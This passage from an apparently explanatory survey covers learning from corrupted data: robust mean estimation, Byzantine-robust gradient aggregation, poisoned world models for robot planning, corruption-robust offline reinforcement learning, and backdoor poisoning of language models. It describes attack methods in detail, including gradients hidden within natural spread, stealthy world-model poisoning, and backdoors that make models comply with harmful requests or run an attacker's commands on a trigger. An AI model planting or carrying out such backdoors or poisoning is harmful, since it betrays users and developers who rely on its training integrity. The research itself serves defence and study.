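Grouping the reports by user restricts the adversary. An honest user's acceptance rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so a user who reports 100 acceptances stands out by ten standard deviations. Dishonest users have to report rates near the honest ones to remain plausible. The rates are roughly normal, so the earlier limit of 0.066 standard deviations applies. The unavoidable error is therefore 0.066 × 0.05 = 0.0033, an eighth of the error for pooled data.

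*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) proves the general result that if each source supplies k points and a share ε of the sources is dishonest, the best possible error in total variation distance is of order ε/√k. If two distributions are a small distance δ apart, their batches of k points are about δ√k apart, because small differences accumulate over a batch. The adversary can hide a distance of only about ε between batches, so the δ it can hide is at most of order ε/√k. More reports per user would lower this limit, but more users would not. With 10,000 reports per user, the error in the example falls to 0.00033.

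This calculation assumes that all honest users have the same underlying rate. Qiao and Valiant show that if their distributions may differ from the target by up to η, the error is of order η + ε/√k. Collecting more reports per user doesn't reduce the η term, because all the honest users may differ from the target in the same direction. With ε = 5% and η = 1%, the η term becomes the larger one after about 25 reports per user, ignoring constants.

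Qiao and Valiant stated their guarantee for ε below 1/900. Their main algorithm estimates the probability of every subset of the possible outcomes, and the number of subsets grows from about a million for 20 outcomes to about 10³⁰¹ for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) took up their open question of whether a fast algorithm exists. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), an estimator by Jain and Orlitsky needs about n/ε² batches for n outcomes, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 words and ε = 5%, that is 400,000 users.

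### Combining updates from many participants

In distributed training, the data stay with the participants, or workers. In each round, a server sends out the current model, every worker computes a gradient from its own data, and the server combines the gradients to update the model. Computer scientists call a worker that may send anything "Byzantine". *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single such worker can force any weighted average to any value, by sending whatever gradient brings the average to that value.

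Servers can use robust rules instead of averaging the workers' gradients. Suppose five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 for one coordinate of the gradient, which average 1.02. If two dishonest workers each send −5, the average of all seven is −0.7, which moves the model the wrong way.

- The coordinate-wise median gives 0.9.
- The trimmed mean, also taken coordinate by coordinate, gives 0.87 with two values dropped at each end.
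- Krum picks one worker's whole vector. With n workers, f of them dishonest, it adds up each vector's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the vector with the lowest total. Here each worker has three neighbours, and 0.9 wins with a total of 0.09.

Krum ignores the farthest vectors to defend against collusion. If it counted all distances, some dishonest workers could send remote vectors that pull the overall average away from the honest ones, and another could send exactly that average and be selected.

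Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires more than 2f + 2 workers, where f is the number of dishonest ones, and a true gradient that is large compared with the noise. With 51 workers, 12 of them dishonest, the true gradient must be about 23 times as long as the typical noise in one worker's gradient. That noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training nears its end, so the condition eventually fails. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) improves the bounds for Krum and gives the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, a version that averages several low-scoring vectors.

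Robust rules can fail even when every participant is honest. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) trained a classifier on handwritten digits where one class made up half of the data, another a quarter, and so on. Most gradients came from the two most common classes, so the median and Krum treated gradients from the other eight as outliers, and the model learned only those two.

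### Attacks that hide in the natural spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that sends no extreme values. The dishonest workers estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from their own data, then all send the mean plus a modest multiple of the standard deviation. If 24 of 50 workers are dishonest, their value becomes the median when two honest workers send values beyond it. Baruch and colleagues calculate that this allows a shift of 1.75 standard deviations.

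Krum is especially vulnerable. When the shift is one standard deviation in every coordinate, each false vector is as far from an honest vector as two honest vectors are from each other. But the false vectors are identical, so the distances between them are zero and they have the lowest totals.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers. Without it, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. To disrupt training, they made 20% of the workers dishonest and used a shift of one standard deviation. They reported drops in accuracy of 28% for averaging, 45% for the trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan (which selects candidates with Krum and then trims them) and 66% for Krum. These drops must be relative, since a model with 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points. The second column of the table gives the accuracies they imply. For the backdoor, 12 workers used shifts of at most 0.2 standard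 deviations.

| Rule | Accuracy after disruption | Accuracy with the backdoor | Triggered images misclassified as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

Plain averaging did best because the 80% of workers who were honest diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations. It is still not a defence, since a single worker can defeat it by sending an enormous vector. In a test on handwritten digits with larger shifts, the backdoor worked every time against averaging too.

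### Momentum and mixing

A small shift in each round adds up over thousands of rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds can have an error of order εσ²/c, however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and c measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all rules of this kind.

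Their remedy is momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient

Averaging over time cancels most of the noise in honest updates but not a constant shift. With momentum β = 0.9, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 23% of its original value if the rounds are independent. A shift of one original standard deviation is then 4.4 times the standard deviation of the remaining noise, and a robust rule can remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a rule that limits how far any one update can pull the result, and prove that training then converges at the best possible rate.

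Momentum works only if the dishonest workers stay the same throughout. If attackers can change identities between rounds, the lower bound applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

Their proof also assumes that all workers draw data from the same distribution. When workers hold different kinds of data, their gradients differ even without noise, and averaging over time does not remove the differences. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes replacing each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, before applying a robust rule. In the example with seven workers, every honest value becomes 1.02 and both false values become −1.48. The median and the trimmed mean then both return 1.02, which is exactly the average of the honest values.

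Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, tested mixing with a trimmed mean on a small regression task. Seven honest workers held one distinct data point each, and three dishonest workers tried four attacks, including the one by Baruch and colleagues. Training still succeeded, although earlier theory could not explain why. That theory assumed a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ, which doesn't hold even for least squares. Allouah and colleagues instead let the differences grow with the gradient:

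average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

Under this condition, they prove that the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half for B = 0, a third for B = 1 and a sixth for B = 2. Below it, the loss must exceed its minimum by at least

(G²/8c) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

in the worst case, and a robust form of gradient descent attains this order. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a tight lower bound on the error that differences between honest workers cause in training with noisy gradients. Mixing therefore makes better use of the honest workers' agreement, but it cannot remove the cost of their disagreement.

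### Does diversity make large models impossible to secure?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that this limitation rules out models that are both highly accurate and secure. Large models need vast amounts of text from unverified users, and even honest users differ widely, for example in how they complete "the greatest tennis player is". Training averages what users contribute, so it cannot in general be easier to secure than estimating a mean.

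Their central theorem is that when f of N users are dishonest and each user contributes a vector of length at most Δ, the unavoidable error in estimating the honest users' mean is fΔ/(N − f), which is proportional to the diversity Δ. The proof again uses a dataset that is consistent with two different truths. Suppose 900 users send −1 and 100 send +1, with f = 100. If the 100 who sent +1 are dishonest, the honest mean is −1. If they are an honest minority and the 100 dishonest users are among the other 900, the honest mean is about −0.78. Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases.

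El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect the radius Δ to grow as √d in a model with d parameters. With 10¹² parameters and one dishonest user in a thousand, the squared error cannot be guaranteed to stay below about 10⁶. This figure is large because Δ² is 10¹². The error is 0.1% of the radius in any number of dimensions, but it could still do harm because the adversary can put all of it in one chosen direction.

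A stronger assumption about the honest users reduces the error sharply. In the theorem's proof, the honest users differ along a single line. If they instead differed independently in each parameter, with a standard deviation of 1, they would still be about √d from their centre, but the variance would be only 1 in every direction. The error for bounded variance, which is of order √ε, would then be 0.03 instead of the theorem's 1,000. Reaching 0.03 requires more users than parameters. With a billion users, the largest sample variance in any direction is about 1,060, which raises the error to about 1.

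Real disagreement is probably less scattered. People who share a language, a religion or a political view differ from others in the same direction, so a filter may remove them, as it removed some real people from the genetic data. If a tenth of honest users differ from the rest by a distance D, removing them shifts the mean by 0.1D. The theorem is therefore most relevant when honest users form blocs on a question, and much less relevant when they broadly agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning from similar users can be secure if most are honest and each supplies enough data.

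El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a proof that, for linear and logistic regression under certain assumptions, a poisoned dataset can do as much harm as any false gradient. This responds to another possible objection, that the theorem lets dishonest users send any vector while a data poisoner can only supply data. The proof does not cover neural networks.

Checking the identities of data providers lowers f, which also lowers the unavoidable error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for certifying that each data provider is a distinct person. This stops mass-produced accounts, but it doesn't stop attackers from taking over real people's accounts, as spammers did to attack mail filters.

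Verified users can also reveal which of two truths holds, a possibility the theorem leaves out. In the example with 900 and 100 users, if the minority is honest, it makes up a ninth of the honest users. A random sample of 40 verified honest users would then miss it less than 1% of the time, so if none of the 40 sends +1, the 100 are probably dishonest. For a minority of one in a thousand, the learner would need about 4,600 verified users to keep the chance of missing it near 1%. The sample must also be representative, which is hard to arrange if some groups are less willing than others to identify themselves.

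## Poisoned models of dynamics used for planning

A robot that has to walk needs to know what its actions will do. Many agents learn this from records of the form (s, a, s′), where s is the state before an action, a is the action and s′ is the state that followed. In the simplest case, the learner fits a transition model f that makes the total squared prediction error

Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

as small as possible. This is a regression, so false outputs and leverage points distort it like any other. The agent then plans inside the model. In a common method called model predictive control, it repeats four steps:

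1. Generate many candidate sequences of actions.
2. Predict the states that each sequence would produce, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.
3. Add up the rewards predicted along the way.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the real new state, and plan again.

Step 2 lets small errors grow, and step 4 favours plans whose errors happen to promise too much.

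### How a small bias grows

Suppose a disturbance shrinks by 5% per step, so the true model multiplies the state by 0.95, but poisoned data leads the learner to estimate 0.97. A one-step prediction is about 2% too high. After 50 steps from a starting value of 1, the model predicts 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, while the true value is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

The poison that causes this need not look unusual. Suppose each step also adds random noise with standard deviation 1. The state then has a long-run standard deviation of 3.2. An adversary picks 10% of the records at random and adds 0.2s to the next state in each, so least squares gives 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.97. The typical change is 0.64, less than the noise. The prediction errors in the altered records have a standard deviation of 1.19 instead of 1, so almost no single record looks wrong.

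Frequent replanning limits how much the error grows. Over three steps, the same bias makes the prediction only 6% too high. But a planner that looks only three steps ahead also needs an estimate of how good the final state is, and that estimate is usually learned from data too.

Searching for the best plan adds its own bias, even without an adversary. If 512 candidate plans are equally good and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the plan that looks best is overrated by about 3 on average. An adversary can exploit this by making one bad plan look excellent, because the planner selects the plan with the highest estimated value. Estimates are easiest to falsify for plans that the data rarely cover, because a few false records make up a large share of the relevant data.

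### The loss that no learner can avoid

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of records that also contain rewards. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who inspects all the records and replaces a share ε of them. The paper assumes a linear decision process, in which d known features describe each state and action, and the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in those features. With finitely many states and actions, each state–action pair can have its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

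They prove that a loss of order dHε is unavoidable, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Take 20 states with 5 actions each, which gives 100 state-action pairs and d = 100. At least one pair must account for 1% of the records or less, so suppose one accounts for exactly 1%. An adversary who controls 0.1% of all the records (ε = 0.001) can corrupt a tenth of that pair's records and raise its average reward by 0.1, by changing rewards of 0 to 1. If the alternative action has a reward 0.05 below the inflated average, the learner can't tell whether the rarely tried action is 0.05 better, as it would be if the records were clean, or 0.05 worse, as it is after the corruption. An agent that faces this choice at each of 50 steps may lose 2.5.

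The filter can estimate a mean without the error growing with the dimension. Here, however, the learner has d separate quantities to estimate, and the adversary can concentrate all the corruption on one of them. The bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and never sees the sample, and even if the learner decides beforehand how often to try each action. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 features when 1% of the data is poisoned, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible.

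Zhang and colleagues also give a method that nearly attains the bound. It works backwards from the last step of the episode, using robust regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. If the data cover every direction of the feature space, the remaining loss is of order H³dε at best, and the learner doesn't need to know ε.

### Why incomplete data make ε necessary

Real records rarely cover every action in every state. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of anything the data barely cover. To allow for poisoning, the learner must know how much to subtract, which depends on ε.

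Suppose 10,000 records describe a choice between actions A and B. Only 100 of them are for A, which succeeded 75 times, while B succeeded half the time. If the records are clean, A is better by 25 percentage points. But an adversary who controls 0.5% of the data could have changed 50 of A's failures into successes. A's true success rate would then be 25%, and B would be better by 25 percentage points.

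A learner that performs well on all clean datasets has to choose A, so it fails in the poisoned case. A learner that knows ε may be 0.5% can choose B. This loses 0.25 if the data were clean, but a pessimistic method is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as policies that the data cover well. The guarantee doesn't extend to choosing A, which appears in just 1% of the records. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no method can perform well on both clean and poisoned data without knowing which it has. The difficulty is similar to that of stating a confidence interval when ε is unknown.

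An agent that can still experiment can limit the poison's effect by trying A as often as B. The same 0.5% of poison can then change its estimate of A's success rate by only one percentage point.

### Giving less weight to isolated records

With incomplete coverage, the loss guaranteed by Zhang and colleagues' method grows with √ε, which is 0.1 at ε = 1%, although the lower bound grows only with ε. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, reduced the gap by giving less weight to records that few others can confirm. Their method minimises

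Σ (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)²/σᵢ², with σᵢ² = max(1, uᵢ/α)

where zᵢ is a state and action, yᵢ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and α is a constant that the learner sets. The uncertainty uᵢ measures how much two candidate functions could disagree at record i, compared with their disagreement over the whole dataset. For a line through the origin it is |xᵢ|/√(Σxⱼ²/σⱼ²), so it depends on the inputs and not on the residuals.

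The method therefore acts on leverage points, which Huber's loss does not. In the earlier example with a false point at input 25, least squares through the origin gives a slope of 0.09 instead of 1. With α = 0.5, the weights that satisfy the equation are 1 for each genuine point and 0.32 for the false one, and the slope rises only to 0.23. Since each weight depends on all the others, the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until they barely change.

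Ye and colleagues measure corruption by ζ, the sum of the changes to every record's expected outcome. In ordinary regression, the squared error of the fit can grow in proportion to ζ. With the weights, a change can add error only in proportion to α, so setting α in proportion to 1/ζ keeps the error under control. The loss due to corruption is then proportional to ζ/n for n episodes, times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. In a linear decision process whose data explore every direction, this loss is of order dζ/n, which matches the lower bound. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the records, ζ grows in proportion to n, so collecting more data does not make the loss vanish.

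They tested a version that measures uncertainty by the disagreement among ten neural networks. They ran it on three simulated walking and running robots, with random or adversarial changes to either the rewards or the recorded dynamics. The average return (the total reward in an episode) was 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without weights. The benefit varied widely. When an adversary corrupted the dynamics of the running robot, the weights raised the return from −87 to 4,144, but when an adversary corrupted the rewards of a hopping robot, they raised it only from 651 to 751. The theory requires a known ζ, but in the experiments the researchers tuned α.

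*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to transition models. A model that gives probabilities for the next state is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. The robust version divides each record's log-probability by its uncertainty weight. A record's uncertainty is how much two models' predictions can differ on it, measured in total variation distance, relative to how much they differ on the other records.

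For an agent that learns while acting, they prove that the total loss over T episodes is of order √T + C, ignoring other factors, where C is the total corruption of the transition probabilities. A lower bound shows that the dependence on C cannot be improved. If C is unknown, the learner can set a tolerance for it, but the guarantee is lost if C exceeds that tolerance. A tolerance of about √T adds almost nothing to the loss, but over a million episodes it covers a total corruption of only about 1,000, or roughly one episode in a thousand.

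The proof assumes that the adversary cannot make an impossible transition happen, but someone who edits stored records could insert one. The algorithm also has to search all the candidate models, so it is impractical for large neural networks. Ye and colleagues leave a practical version to future work.

### When only a few features matter

These guarantees are of little use when there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner does not know which. When the data cover only one good policy, the bound on the loss from corruption is then of order √(sε) instead of √(dε), ignoring other factors. If only 10 of 10,000 features matter, the bound is about 32 times smaller.

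The usual form of pessimism subtracts a separate penalty for every state and action. It does not carry over because a learner who doesn't know which features matter has to make those penalties too large. Tran and colleagues avoid these separate penalties by using an actor–critic method, which alternates between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy.

Computation again limits accuracy. The most accurate regression they consider has a squared error of order ε, but it has to search through subsets of features, which is NP-hard. Their fast alternative has a squared error of order √ε. Ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1 at ε = 1%. Clean data also reduce the loss slowly, as N^(−1/4) for N recorded episodes, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

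### When a learner can recover the dynamics exactly

The learner's position is much better if the system is linear, has no ordinary noise, and comes under attack at only some time steps. The state then follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + wₜ

where A is the unknown matrix of the dynamics and wₜ is zero except during an attack. Suppose a single quantity shrinks by 5% per step from 10 to 9.5 and 9.025. An attack then pushes it to 15, after which it shrinks to 14.25 and 13.54. Least squares estimates a multiplier of 1.03, so the model predicts growth instead of decay. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives exactly 0.95, because four of the five transitions fit that value perfectly and the attacked one cannot outweigh them.

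*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proves that this estimator recovers the whole matrix exactly after a finite time, even if the attacks do not average out to zero. The proof requires that every step has a positive chance of being free of attack and that the attacks leave the system able to reach states in every direction. The attacks can even help the learner, because without some disturbance the state would settle down and reveal little about A. In the single-quantity example, if all the attacks push the same way, the unattacked steps must also carry more than half of the total weight, where each step's weight is the size of its starting state.

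Attacks do more damage when the learner sees only some measurements of the state, because each attack also affects later measurements. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) first considers systems in which every effect disappears completely after 2k − 1 steps. A measurement is then clean only if none of the last 2k − 1 steps was attacked. If each step is attacked with probability p, more than half of the measurements are clean whenever

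p < 1/(4k − 2)

and exact recovery is possible under this condition. For k = 5, the limit is 5.6% of steps.

In most systems, the effect of past inputs fades gradually. For these systems, *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) has the learner apply random inputs and choose k, which sets how far back in time the model goes. The error is of order ρ^(k−1), where ρ is below 1 and is smaller for systems in which the effect fades faster, provided that the share p of attacked steps is below 1/(2(k − 1)). With ρ = 0.5, choosing k = 5 gives an error of order 0.06 and tolerates attacks on up to 12.5% of steps. Choosing k = 10 reduces the error to order 0.002 but the tolerated share to 5.6%.

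These results apply to a controller that someone occasionally disturbs. They don't cover an adversary who chooses which stored records to edit. Ordinary noise at the uncorrupted steps would make exact recovery impossible.

### An attack that stays within the model's ordinary error

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked neural transition models used to control simulated robots. Their main target was TD-MPC2, an agent that compares 512 candidate plans of three steps each. The researchers trained its model on a million clean transitions, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 10% of those 5,000, but not the actions, rewards or starting states.

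The attack first looks for a model that is close to the true dynamics but leads the planner to bad decisions. It then alters records so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the agent's model toward this one. For comparison, the researchers also steered the agent's model in a random direction. The table gives average returns over ten runs for six of the twelve tasks in the main experiment.

| Task | Clean model | Random direction | Designed attack | Loss from designed attack |
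|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 25% |
| Pen twirling by a hand | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 22% |
| Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 14% |
| Humanoid-walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 11% |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8% |
| Cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 4% |

The designed attack did more damage than the random one in ten of the twelve tasks, with pushing among the exceptions. The damage depends heavily on the task, and the attacker could not always construct poisoned data that would produce the harmful model. When the researchers installed that model directly, the return on dog-run fell to 270. Its one-step predictions were off by 8.1% on average, compared with 5.2% for the clean model, so a modest rise in prediction error can ruin a planner if the errors affect its choice of actions.

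The errors also compounded. In a test on humanoid-walk with 1,024 candidate plans, poisoning lowered the return from 875 to 656 when the agent planned three steps ahead, and from 812 to 87 when it planned six steps ahead. Each return is an average over only ten episodes, but the difference is large.

The defences that Hu and colleagues tested mostly failed. One detector adds up unusually large prediction errors along each recorded trajectory, using the clean model as a reference. Its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned trajectory gets a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the pushing task, the AUC was 0.86 for an aggressive version of the attack and 0.51 for the stealthy one. At a threshold that falsely flagged 6% of clean trajectories, the detector caught 40% of the poisoned trajectories from the aggressive version and 8% of those from the stealthy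 one.

The detector fails because the attack keeps its changes about as large as the model's ordinary prediction errors. Ordinary errors largely cancel in training, but the poisoned records all push the model in the same direction. A detector that measures only the size of errors misses this shared direction. Filters such as Sever search the gradients for a shared direction, but Hu and colleagues did not test one and do not rule out that stronger detectors would work.

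Trimming has the same weakness. On humanoid-walk, Hu and colleagues used a version of TRIM that discards the 20% of records with the largest errors. In a single training run where the attack had lowered the return from 866 to 521, trimming lowered it further, to 183. They suspect that the poison leads TRIM to discard clean records. Even if it discarded only clean records, the poisoned share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%, which seems too little to explain the whole drop. The discarded records may also have been the most useful for training the model.

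More clean data helped somewhat. With 500 poisoned records, the return in this setting was 521 for a dataset of 5,000 and 679 for one of 25,000. Learners who keep their records in order can also do a simple check that the next state in each record equals the starting state in the following one. An attacker can alter both states to match, but this restricts the attack. With 5% of the records altered in this way, the return on humanoid-walk was 784.

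Monitoring after deployment can also reveal the damage, but by then the robot is already acting on the poisoned model. On the pushing task, the model's average prediction error rose from 8% to 17%.

The main results are for a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, its weights before fine-tuning and its training objective. This assumption is realistic for models that anyone can download, but less so for private ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers prepared poison with a model trained for one task and used it against a different model trained for many tasks. The return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing, but results varied so much between episodes that these drops are weak evidence.

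### Clean-looking records that produce harmful data

World models can also generate training data for robots. A company might buy recordings of a robot arm at work and use a video model to turn them into many new demonstrations. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest supplier who slightly alters the video frames. The altered recordings still show safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them would behave normally. But a world model that starts from the altered frames can generate demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, even though nobody has tampered with the model itself.

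The researchers tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a public model that generates video from images and a written instruction. They used nine objects that a robot could mishandle, such as a metal fork on a plate meant for the microwave, and judged 20 videos per object by hand. The table gives how often the videos showed the dangerous action, averaged over the nine objects.

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction | No attack |
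|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the model | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Slightly unfamiliar | 42% | 26% | 1% |

The attack's success rate varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. With the unfamiliar camera and a vague instruction, the attack succeeded every time for a toy-box scene with a gun, but only 5% of the time for a bottle of oil near a stove. The model was easiest to mislead where it had the least guidance from training. A supplier can exploit this by choosing unusual objects or camera angles.

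Rathbun and colleagues did not show that these videos produce a dangerous robot. In some videos, objects appeared from nowhere or were grasped in impossible ways, and the software that infers the robot's movements from video was too inaccurate on the new scenes.

In a simpler setting, they did carry the attack through to a trained agent, which learned to navigate inside a world model that predicts the result of each action. They altered 5% of the starting states so that the model's predictions broke down unless the agent took an action the attacker had chosen. The agent learned to take that action whenever it saw the attacker's trigger, and otherwise performed as well as an unpoisoned agent. The attack created this backdoor by changing only the world model's inputs. r2Dreamer, a world model with a different design, was harder to manipulate, so the researchers had to modify the attack and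 alter 25% of the starting states. All these attacks again assume white-box access.

Screening the purchased recordings is therefore not enough to protect a learner, because the dangerous behaviour first appears in the generated data. Screening the generated data is also difficult. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos missed both the attacks and a direct instruction to pick up a handgun.

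## Language models and very small amounts of poison

A language model is a transition model for text. It reads the tokens so far (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most of its training text comes from the open web, so a poisoner can plant text on pages that a crawler will visit, without access to the developer's files. One person can alter only a tiny share of the web. Researchers long assumed that larger models, which train on more text, would take proportionally more poison to corrupt.

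### The 250-document experiments

In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* challenged this assumption with the largest experiments of their kind up to then. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

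The team measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

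Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, but 250 documents were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in all of the models. With 500 documents, the final increases were between about 355 and 460, according to Anthropic's summary, and the results were similar across the four sizes. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

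Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They summarised the results with a fitted curve for the attack's success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3% to 0.03%, but the count hardly changes. The curve is only a convenient description, since other formulas would fit nearly as well.

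The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1,000 training examples, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised that number from 20 to 90. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In one test, a backdoor switched GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from English to German, and further training on about 100 German questions with English answers cut its success rate to below 30%. Those examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a developer would not normally know.

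The main experiments used a simple, low-stakes backdoor. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training, and that the pattern may not hold for models with more than 13 billion parameters.

### Why a tiny share is enough

These results don't contradict theorems that state the damage in terms of ε, because the theorems limit average error. Suppose a share q of honest inputs contains the trigger. Then

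average error = (1 − q) × error without trigger + q × error with trigger

If q is one in a billion, a model that fails every time it sees the trigger adds 10⁻⁹ to the average error. At ε = 0.00016%, a guarantee of order √ε allows an error of about 0.0013, over a million times as much. A robust method can therefore meet this guarantee and leave the backdoor intact.

The poison's local share is close to 1 for such a trigger, and adding clean text does not dilute it. This explains why the number of poisoned examples matters more than their overall share, but not why the attack needs 250 of them instead of 5. The team suspects that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. When they put more poisoned examples into each step, the attack needed more examples in total.

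*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation using a model that can be solved exactly. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts each input by an amount α in a fixed direction, and gives it a false label. If the classifier is linear, the shift must grow as π^(−1/2) to keep the attack working. If the classifier can also learn a feature that detects the shift, π^(−1/4) is enough. With feature learning, cutting the poison by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a shift 10 times as large, instead of 100 times. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only by an amount of order π², so the attack barely affects ordinary test results. The model has a single artificial neuron, but feature learning gave attackers the same advantage in small image classifiers.

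Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists for a user named Michael, under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from data written by its own copy. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

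Their explanation is a regression, which in its simplest form is

trait = a × task + b × trigger

Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the poison fixes only the sum a + b = 1, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task (a) rather than the trigger (b). Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with a harmful trait, where clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

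### Harder behaviours take more poison

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they don't support the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and runs often succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

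Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% poison, the trigger made the agent issue the attacker's command for 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. A prompt counted if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the difference comes from model size, not the amount of poison.

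In this experiment, 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. With a weaker trigger, the success rate was 20% at that level and 1.4% with 2,500 documents, in a single run. So a few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but a reliable agent backdoor may require far more. Later clean training did not remove the backdoor in this experiment, perhaps because, unlike the German questions above, it didn't target the planted behaviour.

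### Poison that competes with honest text

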